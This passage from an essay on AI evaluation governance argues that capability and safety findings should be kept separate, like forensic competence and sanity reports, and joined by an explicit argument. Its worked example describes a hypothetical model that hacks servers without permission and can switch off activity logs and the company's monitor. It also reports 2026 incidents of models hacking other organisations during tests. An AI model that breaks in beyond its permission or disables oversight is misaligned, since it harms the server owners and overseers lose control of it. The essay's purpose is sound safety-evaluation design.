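It is also the best argument for a combined judgement. Someone who has studied all the evidence may notice connections that two separate teams would miss. For example, a model's skill at hacking might help it disable the monitor that the safety finding relies on.

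But an integrated judgement can still list the separate findings behind it. Suppose the company with the software model gives it new tools, and the model now breaks into all ten practice networks instead of eight. If the company recorded the capability finding separately, it can replace that result and check which safety claims depended on it, but if it reported only an overall rating of "low risk", it would have to reconstruct the whole argument.

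The dependence is also mainly one-way, because people judging safety need the capability results but people testing capability don't need to know how good the safeguards are. If they do know, they may search less hard for dangerous abilities, because they expect the safeguards to work regardless of what they find.

### What separation protects if a model has no rights

Much of the legal separation exists to protect the defendant. It limits the reuse of what he says, as in *Estelle v. Smith*, and helps keep an unfit defendant from having an insanity defence he did not choose.

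A model has no privilege against self-incrimination and enters no plea. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that AI systems have no legal personality and suggests that current ones may not be advanced enough to warrant it. Testers therefore don't need a model's permission to use a capability result in a safety finding, and leaving out a relevant result would be irresponsible.

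Some philosophers think AI systems could have interests that matter morally. If they are right, people may owe a model some care in how they test or retrain it. This obligation might rule out certain tests, but it would be a poor reason to hide a model's hacking ability from the people deciding whether it is safe.

Without these rights, the case for separation depends on accuracy and usefulness. The two findings need different evidence, deserve different degrees of confidence, and go out of date at different times. One finding may also influence the other, although the Virginia data do not prove that this happens even with defendants. This case is weaker than the legal one, because a court may have to exclude sound evidence in fairness to the defendant, while a developer has no such reason to ignore what it knows about a model.

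However, a clear report may harm the developer. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press article, covered the aftermath of the incidents in which models under test hacked other organisations. In it, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, said that accountability would depend on what the companies knew, how well they understood what could happen, and what guardrails they had. A clear capability finding records what a company knew, so the company's lawyers might prefer a vaguer one.

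American companies cannot claim the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and giving AI developers a similar protection for capability findings would make little sense. The risk of incrimination is a reason to leave a defendant's account of the offence out of a competence report, but for a developer it is a reason for regulators to insist on a detailed capability finding.

### Copies, versions and makers

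A psychiatrist has only one defendant to examine. The defendant may remember the last interview, his condition changes, and nobody can rerun the offence. Testers can make as many identical copies of a model as they need. They can train one copy to stop refusing and test another as customers will use it. The tests don't interfere with each other and can run at the same time.

One legal reason for assessing fitness before sanity is that an unfit defendant may be unable to take part in a sanity examination. This reason does not apply to a model, which does not have to become "fit" before testers can study its propensities or safeguards. Testers still need the capability results before they can reach a final conclusion on safety.

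Copies would also make it far easier for developers than for courts to test whether combining the questions changes the answers. Developers could give many evaluators the same model and test records, then randomly assign some to make only a capability finding and others to make both capability and safety findings. Any consistent difference between the two groups' capability findings would come from the assignment, since the model and the evidence would be identical.

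But copying a model also copies its faults. If a model tends to break into locked servers, every copy does too, whereas one violent patient does not make others violent.

Developers can also change a model much faster than treatment changes a person. Each finding therefore has to specify the version, tools and safeguards it covers. Keeping capability and safety findings separate makes it clear which work to repeat after a change.

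Developers also often test their own models and can make money from releasing them, whereas court-appointed examiners usually have no stake in the outcome. This conflict of interest strengthens the case for a separate capability finding, because outsiders with enough access can repeat capability tests without knowing how many customers the company has or accepting its view of tolerable risk. Separating the findings does not remove the conflict, though, since a company could bias both.

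### Whether a model can be guilty

The insanity defence matters only for someone who could otherwise be guilty, and it is unclear whether a model could be.

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three ways to assign liability. A court could treat the AI as a tool through which a person commits a crime, hold a programmer or user liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of what they did, or hold the AI itself liable.

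Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, took the last possibility seriously. They argued that there is a coherent theoretical case for punishing an AI, because the law already punishes corporations and some offences do not require a guilty mind. Punishment might also deter harm and express society's condemnation. But they rejected the idea because it could have harmful effects and would require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

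Other proposals give AI systems some legal significance without making them punishable. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project places AI agents between persons and things. It holds that they may intentionally do something criminal but, like children, cannot be culpable. It would punish only people who fail to build in a mechanism for obeying the law or who delegate carelessly. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly argues that the law can recognise artificial agency without attributing personhood, consciousness or moral standing to AI systems.

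Giving AI systems legal personality would raise the practical problem of how to punish them. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the commission's view that an AI system with legal personality would have to be subject to some sanction if it committed a crime. It is hard to see what sanction would work, since a fine would have little effect on a system that owns nothing, and deleting one copy leaves the others running.

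Prosecuting the companies may also be difficult. Tucker reported that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation of the 2026 break-ins to face an extremely high burden, because the models acted autonomously and there was no evidence that anyone had designed them to hack other networks.

Evaluators can make a safety finding without settling any of this. Foucha's acquittal meant that Louisiana could not punish him, but the state still had to consider whether he was dangerous. Likewise, a model that no court could blame may still break into a server. Conversely, a company may be at fault for a careless test even if the model is now safe to use.

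In *The Rise of Machine Criminology*, Tacconelli proposes studying why AI systems behave criminally instead of focusing on whether they are criminally liable. This is much closer to a safety tester's work. Whether or not a model deserves blame, a tester needs to know what makes it break into a server, how often it tries and what would stop it.

Criminal responsibility is a question for a jury because it involves a moral judgement about blame. That judgement doesn't arise for a model, but someone still has to decide how much risk other people should bear. Testers have no more authority to decide that than psychiatrists have to decide guilt.

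## Writing separate findings and deciding on them

A developer can keep the two findings separate by writing three documents in order: a capability finding, a safety finding that explicitly draws on it, and a deployment decision. The company with the hypothetical software model can do this using the results already given and a few new ones.

### Write the questions before testing

Before anyone runs a test, the company writes down what each finding has to answer:

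- Capability: how often can version 1.0, with hacking tools and its refusals trained away, break into ten ordinary practice networks and a copy of a well-defended bank network?
- Safety: if vetted firms give version 1.0 100,000 repair jobs in a year, how often will it break into a customer's server without permission, and how often will a criminal use it to break into someone else's network?

The chief executive also decides that the most harm she would accept in a year is three break-ins on customers' own servers and one successful attack on an outsider. She wants even a cautious estimate of the harm to fall within these limits.

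The safety question has to specify the use, because a finding about customers' use does not cover use in the company's own laboratory. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its products and concluded that they would have prevented it, but the break-in happened during an internal test.

Narrow questions make it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. OpenAI sets some standards early by choosing which scores on its automated tests would suggest a model has reached a threshold. But testers may overlook something alarming that nobody asked about, so each finding also needs a place for unexpected results. If the company rewords a question after testing, it should keep the old wording and explain the change. Readers should be suspicious of an unexplained change that turns a failure into a pass.

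### Finish and date the capability finding

The testers sign the capability finding on 2 March. The model broke into eight of the ten practice networks. With so few networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from 44 to 97 per cent. It failed in all 60 attempts on the bank network, so the upper limit on its success rate there is about 5 per cent if the attempts were independent. The testers also report that, once inside a network, the model could often switch off the software that records activity, which they had not expected.

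A developer may be tempted to delay this finding until it knows the consequences. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An early date for the finding does not remove the temptation, but it lets others see if the developer changes its mind late.

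Testers who rush to finish early can also miss abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public history of its safety policy that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It also finished one round of tests three days late to improve the elicitation, and later extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

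The company can avoid most of the delay by testing copies of the model for both findings at once, as long as it signs the capability finding before the people writing it learn how well the safeguards work. If more training then changes the model, they repeat some of the tests and add a dated note. A sentence such as "the model cannot help attackers because the filter blocks them" would show that they had used the safety argument in the capability finding.

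### State what the safety finding takes from it

The authors of the safety finding begin by listing the capability results that matter to their argument:

| Capability result | What the safety finding does with it |
|---|---|
| Eight of ten practice networks | Assumes that 80 per cent of attacks succeed once a criminal gets past the safeguards |
| No successes in 60 attempts on the bank network | Makes no claim that such networks are safe, because the true rate could be 5 per cent |
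| Can switch off activity records | Tests whether the model can also switch off the company's monitor |

Attaching the whole capability report would leave readers to work out for themselves which results the safety argument depends on, although it would be quicker and leave nothing out.

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it asked Anthropic to complete a similar checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. Other readers did not benefit because METR could not publish the answers at the time, but a developer that writes its own list can publish it.

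The row about switching off records matters most because it connects an ability to a safeguard. OpenAI's rule for this situation is that if staff discover that a model with High or Critical capabilities can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must still hold given that ability. A safety finding is poorly supported if it assumes the model cannot do something and no capability result backs that assumption.

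### Test behaviour and safeguards

OpenAI considered the harm that malicious users might do with Astra separately from the harm that Astra might do without authorisation. The invented company does the same.

It first looks at the model's own behaviour. The model broke in without permission in three of 500 jobs that involved a locked server, while the monitor watched but did not intervene. The testers then stage 200 break-ins, and in half of them they tell the model to switch off the monitor first. The monitor halts 180 of the 200. About one customer job in 50 involves a locked server, so 100,000 jobs would include 2,000 of them:

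2,000 jobs × 0.6% × 10% missed = 1.2 break-ins a year

For misuse, testers pose as criminals who have got hold of an approved customer's account. They get past the safeguards in two of 100 attempts. The company guesses that real criminals will make 20 attempts a year:

20 attempts × 2% × 80% = 0.32 successful attacks a year

For the cautious estimates, the testers replace each measured rate with the upper end of its 95 per cent interval. The rate of unprompted break-ins becomes 1.74 per cent and the monitor's miss rate 15 per cent, which gives 5.2 break-ins a year. The share of criminals who get past the safeguards becomes 7 per cent and their success rate 97 per cent, which gives 1.4 attacks. The figure of 20 attempts is labelled a guess because no test can measure it, and doubling it would double the number of attacks.

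The company has to decide whether to test each safeguard alone or the whole product at once. Whole-product tests are closer to real use and can reveal safeguards that fail together, while separate tests show which safeguards are effective. In 2025 OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, a method it called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard. Separate testing is the better starting point, since a protected model can score badly either because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards work. The company still needs some whole-product tests, such as its misuse exercise. If it gets a good overall result but cannot explain which safeguard produced it, it has done too few separate tests.

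The testers should also measure how the safeguards affect innocent customers. A monitor that wrongly halts 0.5 per cent of harmless jobs would interrupt about 500 in every 100,000. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections could interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to security. The chief executive needs to know about these interruptions, even though they don't make the model more dangerous.

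### Record the decision in a third document

The best estimates for the full release are within the chief executive's limits, but the cautious ones are not. She could order more tests, raise the limits and explain why, or release the model on a smaller scale. She halves the release to 50,000 jobs a year, and assumes that this also halves the number of attempts by criminals:

| Expected in a year | Full release | Half release | Limit |
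|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins on customers' servers, best estimate | 1.2 | 0.6 | |
| Break-ins on customers' servers, cautious estimate | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Attacks on outsiders, best estimate | 0.32 | 0.16 | |
| Attacks on outsiders, cautious estimate | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

She signs the decision on 20 March. It records the use she has approved, the risk she is accepting, the benefits she thinks justify it, and any objections from the testers. It also lists what would reopen the question, such as a new version, new tools, a change to a safeguard, or more break-ins than the cautious estimate.

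The chief executive could put all this in the safety finding instead. Anthropic does something similar in its Risk Reports, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This keeps the reasons close to the evidence, but its writers then have to defend a judgement about benefits as well as a forecast of harm, and readers may mistake a new attitude to risk for new evidence. With a third document, the chief executive can change her mind without anyone rewriting a finding. The procedure has failed if she signs before the findings are complete, or if testers adjust a number after learning what she wants.

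### Change one safeguard

Good monitoring can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Suppose that after six months the invented company wants to switch to a cheaper monitor and leave everything else alone:

| Part of the record | What happens to it |
|---|---|
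| Capability finding | Stands, because the testers made it with the safeguards off |
| Three break-ins in 500 jobs | Stands, unless the model can tell which monitor is running and behaves differently |
| Test of the monitor | Redo. The new one halts 140 of 200 staged break-ins, down from 180 |
| Misuse exercise | Redo, because the monitor was part of it. Testers now succeed in five of 100 attempts, up from two |
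| Safety finding | Recalculate. The best estimates rise to 1.8 break-ins and 0.4 attacks, and the cautious ones to 6.4 and 1.1 |
| Deployment decision | Make it again, because both cautious estimates now exceed the limits |

The chief executive can keep the old monitor or reduce the release to about 23,000 jobs a year, and neither choice requires repeating the hacking tests.

Better hacking tools, by contrast, would mean reopening the capability finding. OpenAI lists other changes that can make its existing reports inapplicable, including letting customers train the model, releasing its weights, and adding a major feature.

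In one real example, the gap in Anthropic's filters led the company to downgrade a verdict from February, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

### The same results as one rating

Suppose the company had published only this about its first release:

"The model's overall cyber risk is low. It is skilled at hacking but seldom breaks in without permission, and its safeguards stop 98 per cent of attacks."

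All of this is a fair description of the results. But a second model, much worse at hacking and with much weaker safeguards, could have the same expected number of attacks and also earn a rating of "low". Both columns below assume ten attempts by criminals a year:

| | The company's model | The second model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 2% | 40% |
| Attacks that then succeed | 80% | 4% |
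| Successful attacks a year | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| If the safeguards fail completely | 8 | 0.4 |
| If new tools make every remaining attack succeed | 0.2 | 4 |

The main worry with the company's model is that its safeguards could fail, while the main worry with the second model is that it could become more capable. A regulator who had only the two ratings would not know what to watch for in either model.

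The merged rating also does not show that the 98 per cent comes from only 100 attempts, that the number of criminals is a guess, or that "low" applies to a release half the size of the one first planned. It groups a break-in on a customer's own server with an attack on a stranger, even though the attack could be much worse. When the company changes its monitor, outsiders cannot work out whether the rating still holds.

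A customer choosing between products may still find a short rating convenient. Publishing one alongside the findings does little harm, as long as nobody uses it in place of them.

### Which legal rules carry over

Some of the courts' practices are useful here, although mostly for different reasons:

- Separate reports protect a defendant who has spoken to an examiner. For a model, they let the company replace one finding and keep the other.
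- A stated purpose tells the examiner which legal test to apply. A finding on a model should likewise name the version, the use and the intended reader. Testers may reuse a result for another purpose, as the psychiatrist in *Estelle v. Smith* should not have done, but they have to check that it fits. Success on ten practice networks may say little about a hospital's.
- Preserved evidence allows a later examination. The company should keep the weights it tested, the tools and settings, and the full transcripts, so that others can repeat a disputed test. It should also keep conclusions that it has since replaced. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it published the original and updated versions together, each with an appendix on the differences.
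- Examiners who stop short of the verdict leave the moral judgement to the jury. Testers can similarly forecast 2.6 break-ins a year without deciding that this is acceptable.

The last practice needs a change. Federal experts may not tell a jury whether they think the defendant was insane, but testers should be free to tell the chief executive what they would do, because she can question them at length. Her decision should record their advice and, if she rejects it, her reasons.

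The rules that protect a defendant, such as the right to silence or the delay of a sanity examination until he is fit for trial, do not apply to AI systems.

### Who writes and who decides

One team could write both findings. It would be more likely to notice that a model's ability to switch off records threatens the monitor, and nobody would have to explain the model to a second group. But people who believe in the safeguards may search less hard for dangerous abilities. It is better to have people who did not build or test the safeguards write the capability finding, then let the safety team see all their evidence and ask for more tests. A company too small for two teams could pay an outside evaluator to write the capability finding.

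Neither team should decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision.

This division of work is sensible, but the group is not very independent. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without the group. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends removing leadership's power to override the group.

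That would prevent a chief executive from releasing a model against the group's advice. But it would also make the advisers responsible for accepting the risk, and leadership would still choose them. A better first step would be for the board to appoint the advisers and for leadership to explain publicly whenever it rejects their advice. The advisers could then speak more freely, and one identifiable person would remain responsible for the release.

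At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs and interprets the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They share the result with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

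The Trust can also request an outside review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly unredacted version of the report. This power is useful because, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

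METR's work shows what the Trust could gain by asking. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

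METR published this in May, too late to affect decisions Anthropic made in February. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board, and outside reviewers get it at about the same time as the board. The company hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust conduct theirs. Finishing them before the chief executive approves the report would be better still.

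OpenAI is trying another arrangement. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The assessors could comment before a release, but they depend on OpenAI for access.

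### The case for one integrated judgement

The best reason to make a single judgement is that risk often comes from a combination of facts. Suppose the model could switch off the monitor in half of its break-ins, but the testers had never told it to. It would be correct to find that the model was skilled at switching off software and that the monitor halted 90 per cent of the staged break-ins. But in real use the monitor would halt only 45 per cent, and the half release would lead to 3.3 break-ins a year instead of 0.6. A single team with all the evidence might have realised this before the release.

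Separate reports can also leave some behavior untested. The capability testers might think it is the safety team's job to find out whether the model becomes reckless in jobs that last for days. The safety team might think the model cannot work for that long and skip the test too, yet both reports could look complete.

Capability thresholds can also be arbitrary. A model that breaks into eight practice networks is hardly different from one that breaks into seven, but a rule could require much stronger safeguards for the first. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it now asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. Outsiders could check these more easily,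 but someone would still have to choose the numbers, as the chief executive in the invented example chose a limit of three break-ins.

A safety case needs all the evidence in one argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misaligned models. Three are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. The report's conclusion depends on ability, propensity and safeguards together. A reader who had to put the argument together from separate reports might do it badly.

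### Separate findings joined by an argument

These are good reasons to bring all the evidence together before deciding, but not to publish only the result. The August Risk Report is a single argument, but readers can challenge its numbered claims one at a time. It is therefore best to write the findings separately and join them with an explicit argument.

The company should make one person responsible for checking how the capability and safety findings combine. That person should list every ability that could defeat a safeguard, with the test that covers it, and ask each team what it has assumed the other will do. In the example, this person would have seen the result about activity records and insisted on the extra instruction in the monitor test. This will not catch every dangerous combination.

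Thresholds can then have a smaller role. Reaching one should trigger more testing and stronger safeguards, and the argument about expected harm should inform the decision to release the model. It matters less whether a threshold is set at seven networks or eight if nobody treats a model just below it as safe.

This middle course has drawbacks. Teams have to write and check three documents, and they cannot finish the joining argument until they have the evidence. If that delays the invented model by two weeks, its customers spend two more weeks with bugs it could have fixed. Calculations can also seem more precise than they are. The forecast of 0.16 attacks a year, for example, rests on a guess about how many criminals will try. The person who writes the joining argument also gains a good deal of influence, because a careless or biased author could leave out the one connection that matters.

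The procedure is also too slow for an emergency. If the company learns that its monitor has failed, it should restrict the model at once and update the findings afterwards. OpenAI's advisory group can process a report urgently, through a fast track for risks that develop quickly. A developer can reasonably restrict a model on much weaker evidence than it would need to release one, because it can lift a restriction later but may be unable to undo an attack.
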